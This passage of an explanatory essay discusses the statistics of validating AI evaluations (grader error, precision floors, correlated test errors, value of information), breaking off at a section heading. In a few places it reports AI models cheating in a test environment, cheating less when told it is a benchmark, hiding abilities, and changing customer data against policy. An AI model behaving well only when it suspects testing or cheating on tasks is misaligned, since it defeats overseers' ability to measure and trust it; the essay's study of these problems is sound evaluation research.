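# When validating an AI evaluation is worth more than running more evaluations

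## The choice between more tests and better-understood tests

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Developers, government institutes and outside firms use evaluations to look for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its supervisors. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and under what safeguards. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding release. If the model fails, the developer assumes that it probably lacks the capability and is safe to deploy.

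How far that assumption holds depends on how often the test misses what it is meant to detect. Suppose a team has a fixed sum left before a release decision, and the model has just passed a test for hacking skill (a pass here always means that the test found nothing dangerous). The team can run the same test more times, add different tests of the same skill, or pay for a validation study. A validation study measures how often a test is right, using cases whose true answer the team knows or can establish separately. Until someone does such a study, the test is uncharacterized, meaning that nobody knows its error rates.

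### How a pass changes the probability of danger

Doctors have long had to interpret imperfect tests, and their terms also apply to AI evaluations. Sensitivity is the probability that a test detects a property when it is present, and specificity is the probability that the test comes back negative when the property is absent. For example, an evaluator might run a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 200 models, 20 of which have a dangerous capability.

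| | Capability present | Capability absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports the capability | 18 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 36 |
| Test reports nothing (a pass) | 2 (false negatives) | 162 (true negatives) | 164 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity (18 of 20) and specificity (162 of 180) come from reading down the columns. A team deciding about a release knows the test result but not whether the model is dangerous, so it needs to read along the rows. Of the 164 models that pass, 2 (1.2%) are dangerous, and half of the 36 that the test flags are harmless.

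Bayes' rule does the same calculation for a single model. Let p be the probability of danger before the test, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Then

P(dangerous | pass) = p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp]

With p at 10% and sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, a pass again lowers the probability of danger to 1.2%. With a sensitivity of 50% instead, the probability falls only to 5.8%, and with 20% it falls only to 9.0%. A team that doesn't know whether its test has a sensitivity of 20% or 90% therefore can't tell whether a pass is strong evidence or almost none.

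The starting probability also matters. At a p of 30%, the same three sensitivities give 4.5%, 19% and 28%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that clinicians usually treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while the meaning of a result depends on how common the condition is. Doctors can often take p from the prevalence of a disease. A new AI model has no obvious population to count, so p is a judgement, and *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* discusses the controversy that such judgements cause even in medicine. A validation study supplies the other two numbers in the formula, sensitivity and specificity, but p remains a judgement. A medical commentary on *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* says that researchers commonly measure a test's errors on a selected group whose condition they have established by better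 means, and then combine those errors with the prevalence.

### Errors of the grader and errors of the whole test

"The test was wrong" can mean two different things. Most evaluations consist of many tasks, and a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) scores the response to each. The grader can score a response incorrectly. The whole test can also miss a capability the model has, even if every response received the right score.

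*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. A test has "outcome validity" when a positive score indicates success at the task, and "task validity" when an agent can do the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks the paper assesses, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair jobs, has an outcome validity flaw because it scores repairs with unit tests that some incorrect repairs pass. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, has a task validity flaw because some of its requests are deliberately impossible and the right response is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that returned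 only empty responses succeeded on 38% of the tasks in its airline section without any knowledge of ticketing rules.

Both of those flaws inflate the model's score. In a test for danger, they would cause false alarms, but missing a real danger is more worrying. Barnett and Thiergart identify two ways that can happen. Evaluators may fail at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools and further training. Or the proxy task may not be a necessary step towards the harm, so a model that fails it could still cause the harm by another route.

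*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), another agent benchmark, shows how loosely the two levels connect. It compared its automatic grader with human verdicts on 975 annotation cards. Humans judged 718 of them successes, and the grader credited 488 of those, or 68%. Humans judged the other 257 failures, and the grader rejected 231 of those, or 90%. The paper defends this strictness on the grounds that humans agreed with 94.9% of the successes the grader credited, so the scores are a lower bound on ability. That is reasonable for ranking models. But in a test for dangerous capabilities, where succeeding at the task is the danger, the same grader would miss about a third of the dangerous successes.

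A grader that misses some successes does not necessarily make the whole test miss a dangerous model. Suppose such a test has 100 tasks and raises an alarm at 20 successes. A model that truly completes 60 would get credit for about 45 from this grader, which is still enough to raise the alarm. But if the grader were perfect and poor prompts led the same model to complete only 10 tasks, the test would raise no alarm, even though all 100 scores were correct and an audit of the grader would find nothing to fix. High agreement between a grader and human experts therefore does not measure the test's sensitivity. Flagging every strongly capable model in a trial does not show that the grader is accurate either, because grading errors could still make the test miss a model close to the threshold.

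### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if it gives the right answer. Repeating a test is easy, but it checks only reliability.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found that an AI grader can be consistent and still often wrong. Im ran AI agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in the airline and retail parts of a successor to τ-bench, and had the grader judge each transcript twice. The grader repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, in only 56.2% of the conversations. Two people then labelled a sample of 120 without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. Weighted to represent the full set, the grader matched their labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly 58.4% of the time. Nearly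 all of its errors were wrong approvals. In 39.9% of conversations it passed what the humans rejected, and in only 1.8% it rejected what they passed. The human review also confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had changed a customer's data against policy. The grader passed all 11, and because it so rarely changed its verdict, running it more times would probably have produced more passes.

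Other studies find the same pattern. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI graders over about 541,000 judgments. Two graders in commercial use had retest consistency above 0.95, but the order of two answers strongly influenced which one they preferred. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 2,377 student essays. The models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks, yet on one set of essays the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging repeated marks from one model made its score more stable but no more accurate.

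Validity also depends on what claim the result is used to support, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning*. A model's failure to complete the tasks in a hacking test may be good evidence that it could not do so with those prompts and tools. The claim that the model cannot help a determined attacker is much broader, so it needs more evidence.

### Three kinds of validation, and what they are worth

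Validation studies differ mainly in where the right answers come from. One kind runs the test on known-capability models, which have been shown independently of the test to have or lack the capability. The share of capable models that the test flags estimates the sensitivity of the whole test. A second kind, calibration, compares scores with trusted labels or real outcomes, often using a calibration set of responses that both the usual grader and a more expensive expert have scored. A third kind compares several evaluators on the same material. It is easy to arrange and shows where evaluators disagree, but without trusted labels it cannot show which is right. Im's study combined the second and third kinds, so its results could show more than that the evaluators differed.

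The trusted answers can also be wrong. According to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, medical researchers increasingly write "reference standard" instead of "gold standard" because they have come to doubt that the standard is beyond dispute. A small check in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) suggests why AI researchers should be similarly careful. An automatic grader for a safety benchmark agreed with a human annotator 74.1% of the time before the annotator had trained on the scoring rules, and on 80% of 200 responses in a later round. Some of the apparent grader errors in the first round may have been the annotator's.

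Good labels also take work. In Im's study, generating and judging all 2,160 conversations cost less than $100 in fees. The 120 human labels required two annotators, a meeting to align their criteria, a second round of judging on one question, and another meeting about the 62 conversations on which they still disagreed. Understandably, teams with money to spend tend to find another batch of runs more convenient.

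Whether to validate an existing test or run more tests depends on how much each would improve a decision. The team from the beginning has a prior probability of danger of 10%, a test with a specificity of 90%, and a pass. If it will release the model only when the probability of danger is below 3%, it should release if the test's sensitivity is 90% and hold back if it is 50%. A study that could tell these cases apart may prevent a dangerous release or a needless delay, and its value comes from the harm or cost it can be expected to avoid. If the team would release at anything below 15%, the same study has no value for this decision, because even a sensitivity of zero would put the probability of danger after a pass at only 11%. Extra tests can be valued in the same way and compared with the study, although a proper calculation also needs a probability for each result that a study might return.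 More tests will sometimes be the better choice, for instance when the existing ones leave out a whole route to harm.

Regulators face a version of this problem. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) asks when European Union law may require a developer to carry out an evaluation. It answers that regulators must weigh the evaluation's informational value against its burden, which it calls an open challenge. (The paper also asks for evaluations to be "sensitive" and "specific", but it uses those words to mean able to register changes in performance and closely tied to a particular risk, not the two probabilities defined above.) One of its examples is HonestCyberEval, a hacking test that shows the model the section of code containing the flaw. Failure despite this help is informative, while success is only a weak sign of danger,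 so the test should have high sensitivity and low specificity as defined above. That argument rests on the test's design, though, and still assumes that the evaluators got the model's best effort.

### The calls for a science of evaluation, and current practice

The demand for better-understood tests took shape in early 2024. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) asked whether evaluators measure the right quantity and how far anyone can trust the results. New prompting techniques kept raising models' scores, which made it hard to tell whether a negative result would hold up once someone found a better technique. Two months later, Gal's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024) opened with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected laboratory conditions and cut their emissions during the test. On the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the level that US rules allowed,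 which repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws on the history of other fields to argue that AI evaluators should refine their measures, for example by comparing test results before release with what happens afterward. Early thermometers gave divergent readings, and efforts to calibrate them improved both the instruments and the understanding of temperature. The paper concludes that for many questions about safety in real use, no valid and reliable evaluation exists yet. Two broader documents describe similar limits in tests for dangerous capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend so heavily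 on the examples and prompts chosen that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 AI benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. The team used keywords and an AI model to filter 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the benchmarks that remained. Of the reviewed papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including those of safety terms such as "harmlessness".

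The 53.4% figure overstates how many tests have known error rates. The reviewers counted an argument that the tasks came from real work as evidence of validity, but such an argument doesn't give a test's sensitivity or specificity. The review also has limits that could bias the figure in either direction. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may include many of the tests that release decisions depend on, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate.

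More recent evidence is no more encouraging. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) write that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated in this way. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models alike. For safety concepts such as refusing harmful requests, the rankings often correlated weakly. Across the refusal, reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. Weak correlation does not prove that any one of these benchmarks is bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several things. But it complicates adding a second test. If the new test disagrees with the old one, the team still has to find out which of them, if either, measures the danger it cares about.

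## Finding out whether more testing can still reduce the uncertainty

Before a team pays for another batch of test runs, it can calculate how much of its remaining uncertainty the batch could remove. To do this for grader errors, it needs a calibration set with expert labels. Errors that affect a whole test, or several tests at once, require a different formula. In both cases, the uncertainty falls as testing continues but levels off above zero.

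### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model complies with dangerous requests, and an AI grader flags each response that it judges compliant. Let T be the true rate of compliance and Q the rate at which the grader raises a flag. The grader catches a share Se (its sensitivity) of the compliant responses and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp (one minus its specificity) of the others, so

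Q = T × Se + (1 − T)(1 − Sp)

Solving for T gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

T = (Q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a true rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the grader flags 17% of responses. Real compliance accounts for 8 of those 17 percentage points and false alarms for the other 9. The correction gives 0.07 / 0.7 = 10%, which is the true rate.

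If the evaluator skips the correction, extra runs only make the wrong answer look more certain. The usual 95% interval around 17% extends 3.3 points either way after 500 runs and 1.0 point after 5,000. Neither interval contains 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this problem at 21 true rates, with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses each time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the grader's two kinds of error canceled out. Intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time, as a 95% interval should.

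### The precision floor

The corrected rate depends on three estimates (Q, Se and Sp), and each comes from a limited sample. A small error in any of them shifts the result by that error times a slope. Writing J for Se + Sp − 1, the slopes are 1/J for Q, (1 − T)/J for specificity and −T/J for sensitivity. Squaring each slope, multiplying by the sampling variance of the estimate and adding the results gives the variance of the corrected rate:

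Variance = [Q(1 − Q)/n + (1 − T)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of test runs, m₀ the number of negative calibration cases (responses the expert judged harmless) and m₁ the number of positive ones. The formula assumes that the calibration set is independent of the test runs.

Only Q(1 − Q)/n depends on the number of runs. As n goes to infinity it disappears, and the two calibration terms remain. They set the precision floor, which as the half-width of a 95% interval is

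1.96 × √[(1 − T)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J

The table applies both formulas to the grader above.

| Test runs | Calibration cases (positive + negative) | 95% half-width | Share of variance from test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 + 50 | 11.8 points | 16% |
| 5,000 | 50 + 50 | 10.9 points | 2% |
| Unlimited | 50 + 50 | 10.8 points | 0% |
| 500 | 100 + 100 | 9.0 points | 27% |

An extra 4,500 runs narrow the half-width by 0.9 points, while an extra 100 calibration cases narrow it by 2.8. If all 100 of the new cases were negative, the half-width would fall further, to 7.9 points. Compliance is rare in this example, so most responses are harmless, and a small mistake about the false-alarm rate applies to nearly all of them. (Some of these intervals extend below zero, which a rate can't do. Lee and colleagues cut them off there.)

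The floor also depends heavily on J, which measures how well the grader separates compliant responses from harmless ones. With the same 100 calibration cases, a grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 would have a floor of 61 points, and collecting more of its scores would not make them useful.

AI studies already work close to this limit. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of remarks from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On the calibration set of 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. If 10% of the pairs were truly similar and the pairs were independent, the formula gives a floor of 3.9 points, and over 99% of the variance comes from the calibration set. Classifying another 65,000 pairs would therefore have barely reduced the uncertainty.

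Expert labels sometimes reduce uncertainty more when used without the grader. If the expert in the worked example had labelled 100 randomly chosen test responses, the half-width would have been 5.9 points, well below the grader's floor. Lee and colleagues checked seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to beat using the same number of human labels directly, although one grader was on an easier benchmark.

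A dispute early in the Covid-19 pandemic shows how much a small uncertainty about specificity can matter when the true rate is low. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, found 50 positives, and reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. The test had come back negative for 399 of 401 people known to be uninfected. That is an excellent result, but the false-positive rate could still have been high enough to explain most or all of the positives. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the figures in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, and their 95% interval for the share infected ran from 0 to 1.8%. By the formula above, testing unlimited further residents would have reduced the half-width only from about 0.95 to 0.82 percentage points.

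### A survey that could not reach its target

The clearest demonstration of the floor is in a public health paper, *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* (Liu, 2026). Liu plans a hypothetical survey to estimate the share of a Chinese population that currently has depression. The survey would use a short questionnaire, the PHQ-9, and correct the result with the Rogan-Gladen formula. The target is a 95% half-width of two percentage points.

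The questionnaire's error rates came from a study of 1,045 residents of one Shanghai community, who also took a diagnostic interview. The interview identified 28 people with depression and 1,017 without. Sensitivity and specificity were both 0.86. When Liu treated these two figures as exact, the plan needed 9,247 survey invitations. Once Liu allowed for the limited size of the Shanghai study, the uncertainty could not fall below 0.0292, so no number of invitations could meet the target. Uncertainty about specificity accounted for 97.32% of the variance that came from the Shanghai study.

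Raising the number of people without depression in the validation study to 2,500 lowered the floor to 0.0190, just below the target. The survey would still need 83,583 invitations, because the validation study alone accounted for nearly all of the permitted uncertainty. With 5,000 people without depression, the survey would need 15,705 invitations, and with 10,000 it would need 11,170.

Liu then compared two ways of spending nearly the same budget, assuming that each validation participant cost five times as much as an invitation. The first plan kept the Shanghai validation sample and spent the rest of the budget on 40,334 invitations. For the second, Liu chose the sizes of both samples together, which gave 21,708 invitations and 4,778 validation participants, 240 with depression and 4,538 without. Liu simulated each plan 10,000 times, varying the true rate of depression, the questionnaire's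 accuracy and the conditions of the survey. The joint plan met the precision target in 53.15% of simulations, and the plan that kept the Shanghai sample met it in 0.03%. A joint plan with twice the budget met the target in every simulation.

Liu assumed the costs and used simulated surveys, so the exact percentages wouldn't carry over to an AI test. The floor still applies because it follows from the same formula. A later section covers how to find the best split between the two kinds of spending.

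### When the error rates change

A larger calibration set lowers the floor only if its error rates apply to the model under test. The variance formula does not account for this problem, known as transport. Liu also simulated a population in which the questionnaire's specificity was 0.80, while the analysis still used 0.86 from the original validation. The resulting estimates were biased by 8.11 percentage points, although only 2.7% of people had the condition. With the doubled budget, all 10,000 simulated intervals were narrow enough to meet the target, but none contained the true rate. Measuring specificity again in the new population brought the share of intervals containing the true rate back to 94.83%.

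Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration set and the test have different proportions of positive cases, as long as the grader treats positives and negatives the same way in both. AI graders do not always meet that condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that when Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Here, correcting both models' scores with one model's calibration set could lead evaluators to conclude confidently that the worse model was better.

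*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about a comparison it corrected using an audit of 288 responses. The corrected difference between two conditions could be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points. A bigger audit would narrow that range, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the audited responses resembled the 300 under test.

### Errors that several tests share

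Correcting the grader can't help if the model never displayed the ability in the first place. A team might therefore run several different tests and hope that their errors cancel out. How well this works depends on r, the correlation between the errors of any two tests. If n tests have errors of similar size, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one test. That is the variance that a smaller number of fully independent tests would give, and the smaller number is the effective number of tests:

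Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten tests with r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent tests, and a hundred are worth about 1.98. The effective number of independent tests can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

Two tests may agree because both are accurate, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. Errors can also be correlated when tests disagree. For example, two benchmarks that rank models differently could both fail to detect a model that hides its abilities.

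Shared errors matter most when a model passes every test. Suppose each test has a sensitivity of 50%. Two independent tests would both miss a dangerous model 25% of the time, but with a correlation of r = 0.5 they would both miss it 37.5% of the time. Ten independent tests would all miss it about 0.1% of the time. With r = 0.5, that rises to about 18% under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated yes-or-no results.

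The same formula applies to the prompts within one test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates. If 500 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, they carry about as much information as 147 independent prompts. Kaur also argues that a human attacker who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response, has carried out one trial. The n in the variance formula should be the effective number of independent trials, or the interval will be too narrow.

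Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for a panel of nine AI graders from seven model families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine graders equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar graders could raise that to at most about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Nine independent graders of the same quality would be right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

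Some of those errors may reflect ambiguous questions on which people disagreed too, but the effective number rose only to 2.67 on questions where at least 80% of the people gave the same answer. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 grader configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated more strongly between graders from the same model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a grader from another family raised the effective number more than adding another prompt. In *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of a 13-grader pool, the effective number had a ceiling of about 2.0 on two datasets and 1.4 on a third.

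These figures describe graders, and r for whole tests of dangerous capabilities could be higher or lower. To measure it, a team needs cases where the truth is known, such as models whose capabilities are already established. Until it has those, it can at least look for shared causes of error.

Evaluators often use the same prompts, tools and compute limits for every test in a set. If weak elicitation leads one test to understate a model's hacking skill, the next test will probably understate it too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a single agent set-up throughout, and describes its results as a conservative lower bound because better elicitation could raise them.

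Ten tests that use **a single grader** share its systematic errors, such as the tendency Im found to approve responses that should be rejected.

**The same unrealistic setting.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Overstating the problem is less dangerous than understating it, but repeating the tests would only have measured the wrong rate more precisely. Question format can have a similar effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge the risk from dangerous knowledge, but leaves testing that prediction to future work.

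**Models that recognise tests.** A model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could pass every test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports preliminary work that placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark reduced that to 7%. The same line reduced its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%.

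Even if a model recognises tests, r may not be close to 1. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, moved the results in opposite directions. Two tests with different apparent purposes might therefore have different errors. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that "evaluation awareness" covers at least three weakly related traits, with only one of 15 correlations between its measures statistically significant. Other kinds of evidence may also have different errors, which is one reason to combine tests with monitoring of real use and adversarial audits, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes.

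### Signs that testing has reached its limit

A team with a calibration set can check the grader's floor directly. If test runs account for a share s of the variance, unlimited further runs would narrow the interval by a fraction 1 − √(1 − s). In the worked example, s is 16% after 500 runs, so further runs could narrow the interval by at most 8%. If the floor is wider than the decision can tolerate, as in Liu's survey, the team can stop adding runs, because no number of them will be enough.

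A corrected rate at or below zero is another warning. If the grader in the example flagged only 8% of responses, the formula would give −2.9%. Gelman and Carpenter explain that the corrected rate is negative when the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. Every flag might be false, so the team needs to check some of the flagged responses or measure specificity better.

More runs can still help when a test flags nothing. Kaur calculates that zero harmful responses to 520 independent prompts puts the rate of harmful responses below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This holds only if the grader misses nothing. If it catches 80% of harmful responses, the limit rises to 0.72%, and if it catches only 20%, the limit rises to 2.9%. Doubling the number of prompts would roughly halve both limits, but the second would still be four times the first, and only validating the grader can show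 which one applies.

Without a calibration set, the team can't calculate a floor, but it can try out plausible error rates. Suppose an uncharacterized grader flags 17% of responses, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and its specificity anywhere from 0.83 to 1. The true rate could then be anything from 0 to 34%, whether the 17% came from 500 runs or 5 million. (Some methods estimate error rates without known answers, but they need strong assumptions of their own.)

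Shared errors don't appear in any of these intervals, so the team has to look for them by changing the test. It can switch the grader, give the model better tools or more compute, or change what the prompt implies about the test's purpose. If a change moves the score by more than the width of its interval, as a one-sentence change did for Fable 5.2, the team can't find out which score is closer to the truth by running the original version another thousand times.

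## Working out what a validation study is worth

The precision floor shows how much uncertainty will remain after more testing, but a team must also decide whether reducing that uncertainty is worth the money. Health economists answer such questions with value-of-information analysis, which compares the expected outcome of a decision with and without a proposed study. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the decision is usually whether to release a model. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) introduces the method for people who fund medical research, and *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formulas.

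### The procedure

The calculation has five steps:

1. List the possible actions, and the loss from each one if the model is dangerous and if it is harmless.
2. State a probability that the model is dangerous, and probabilities for the possible values of the test's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Find the best response to each test result given those beliefs, and work out the expected loss.
4. For each result that the validation study could return, update the beliefs about the test's error rates, find the best response to each test result again, and work out the new expected loss.
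5. Average the losses from step 4, weighting each by the probability of that validation result. Subtract the average from the loss in step 3.

In symbols, let θ stand for everything the team is unsure about. Let d be a plan, such as "release after a pass and restrict otherwise", and let L(d, θ) be its loss. Without a study, the team has to choose one plan on its current beliefs, so its expected loss is

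L₀ = min over d of E[L(d, θ)]

If the team could learn θ exactly, it would choose the best plan for each possible truth. The saving is the value of perfect information:

Value of perfect information = L₀ − E[min over d of L(d, θ)]

A real study returns a result x that only shifts the team's beliefs. Its value of sample information is

Value of sample information = L₀ − E over x of [min over d of E(L(d, θ) | x)]

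Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the first two formulas with three treatments in five equally likely scenarios. Treatment Y has the best average, at 13 units of health, although another treatment beats it in three of the five. Someone who knew the scenario and always chose the best treatment would average 15 units, so perfect information is worth 2 units per patient.

A validation study usually addresses only some of the unknowns, such as the sensitivity. Rothery and colleagues call the value of learning those unknowns with certainty the "value of partial perfect information". No study of the same unknowns can be worth more, so if a study costs more than that, a team can reject it without working out what its results might be.

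### A release decision

Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 units, and restricting a harmless one would cause a loss of 10. The other two outcomes cause no loss. If q is the probability of danger, the expected loss is 100q from releasing the model and 10(1 − q) from restricting it. These are equal when q is 1/11, so the team should release the model only if q is below about 9.1%. Without any test, it should restrict the model, at an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

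The team has a test with a specificity of 0.95. Its sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, perhaps because nobody knows how well the test draws out a model's abilities. The table compares two plans. Under both, the team restricts the model if the test flags it.

| Sensitivity | Risk after a pass | Loss if a pass leads to release | Loss if the team always restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 2.4 | 8 |
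| 0.3 | 15.6% | 14.4 | 8 |
| Unknown (average 0.6) | 9.5% | 8.4 | 8 |

The 2.4 in the first row is the sum of two expected losses. There is a 2% chance (0.2 × 0.1) that the model is dangerous and passes, which contributes 2. There is a 4% chance (0.8 × 0.05) that it is harmless and gets flagged, which contributes 0.4.

When the team doesn't know the sensitivity, the risk after a pass is 9.5%, just above the threshold. The team restricts the model whatever the test result, so the test is worth nothing to it. If the team could learn the sensitivity exactly, it would release after a pass when the sensitivity was 0.9 and always restrict when it was 0.3. Its expected loss would fall from 8 to 5.2, the average of 2.4 and 8, so learning the sensitivity is worth 2.8. Learning whether the model itself is dangerous would be worth the full 8, because the team would never make a mistake.

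A formula from *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, a paper on medical diagnosis, provides a check. With this example's numbers, the gain from following the test instead of always restricting is

0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − Se) × 100 = 20 × (Se − 0.62)

This gives a gain of 5.6 when the sensitivity is 0.9 and a loss of 6.4 when it is 0.3. A team that knows the sensitivity can take the gain and avoid the loss, so knowing it is worth half of 5.6, or 2.8. Under the formula, a pass justifies release only if the sensitivity is above 0.62.

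All of this value comes from cases where the model passes, because the team will restrict a flagged model whatever the test's sensitivity is. The study is therefore worth nothing after a flag, and after a pass it is worth 2.8 divided by the probability of a pass, 0.84, which gives 3.3. If there is time, it makes sense to run the test first and commission the validation study only after a pass.

### When a study is worth nothing

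Allenbrand (2026), in *DECIDE-Lab*, proves that a medical test has no value if the same action is best after every possible result. The proof also applies to validation studies. If one plan is best whatever the study finds, the team will follow that plan with or without the study. The plan's expected loss, averaged over all possible findings, equals its expected loss before the study, so the team pays for the study without reducing that loss.

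In the release example, a team that knew only that the sensitivity was either 0.7 or 0.9 would release after a pass either way, because both values are above 0.62. If it knew only that the sensitivity was either 0.3 or 0.6, it would restrict either way. A study that told the two values apart would help the team understand its test, but it would not affect the release. Fenwick and colleagues make the same point about medical research, that the most uncertain quantity in a model is not necessarily the one most worth studying.

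Uncertainty about specificity dominated the precision floor when the aim was to estimate a low rate of harmful behaviour, but in this example learning the specificity alone is worth nothing. Even if the specificity were 1, a pass with an average sensitivity of 0.6 would leave the risk at exactly 9.1%, where releasing and restricting are equally good. A team that chose its validation study to narrow an interval might therefore spend its money measuring the wrong error rate.

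### Trying the test on five known-capability models

No study reveals the sensitivity exactly, so suppose instead that the team can try the test on five models known to have the dangerous capability. The test will detect all five 59% of the time if its sensitivity is 0.9, but only 0.2% of the time if it is 0.3. The team can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each sensitivity based on the number detected, then use those probabilities to recalculate the risk after a pass.

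| Models detected | Probability of this result | Risk if the new model passes | Response to a pass | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 42.3% | 15–16% | Restrict | 8 |
| 3 | 10.3% | 11.4% | Restrict | 8 |
| 4 | 17.8% | 3.7% | Release | 3.4 |
| 5 | 29.6% | 2.6% | Release | 2.4 |

The weighted average loss is 5.5, so the study is worth about 2.5. If one unit stands for $1 million, the team should pay up to $2.5 million for it.

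The first few models provide most of the value. A study with one known-capability model is worth 1.6, a study with five is worth 2.5, and a study with ten is worth 2.7, close to the limit of 2.8. Five models still give a very imprecise estimate of the sensitivity. If the test detected all five, an exact 95% interval would run from 48% to 100%. The study is valuable anyway because the team only has to tell a good test from a poor one. That is easier here than in practice because the example allows only two possible sensitivities.

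*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) describes a similar process in forensic science, where a juror or investigator must decide how much weight to give an expert's conclusion. In its simulated example, the conclusion should multiply the odds by 19, and the weight the recipient gives it gets closer to 19 as they see more validation results. The paper argues that validation should let recipients form their own interpretation instead of taking the expert's word. A release team can use its five results in the same way.

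### The same money spent on repetition

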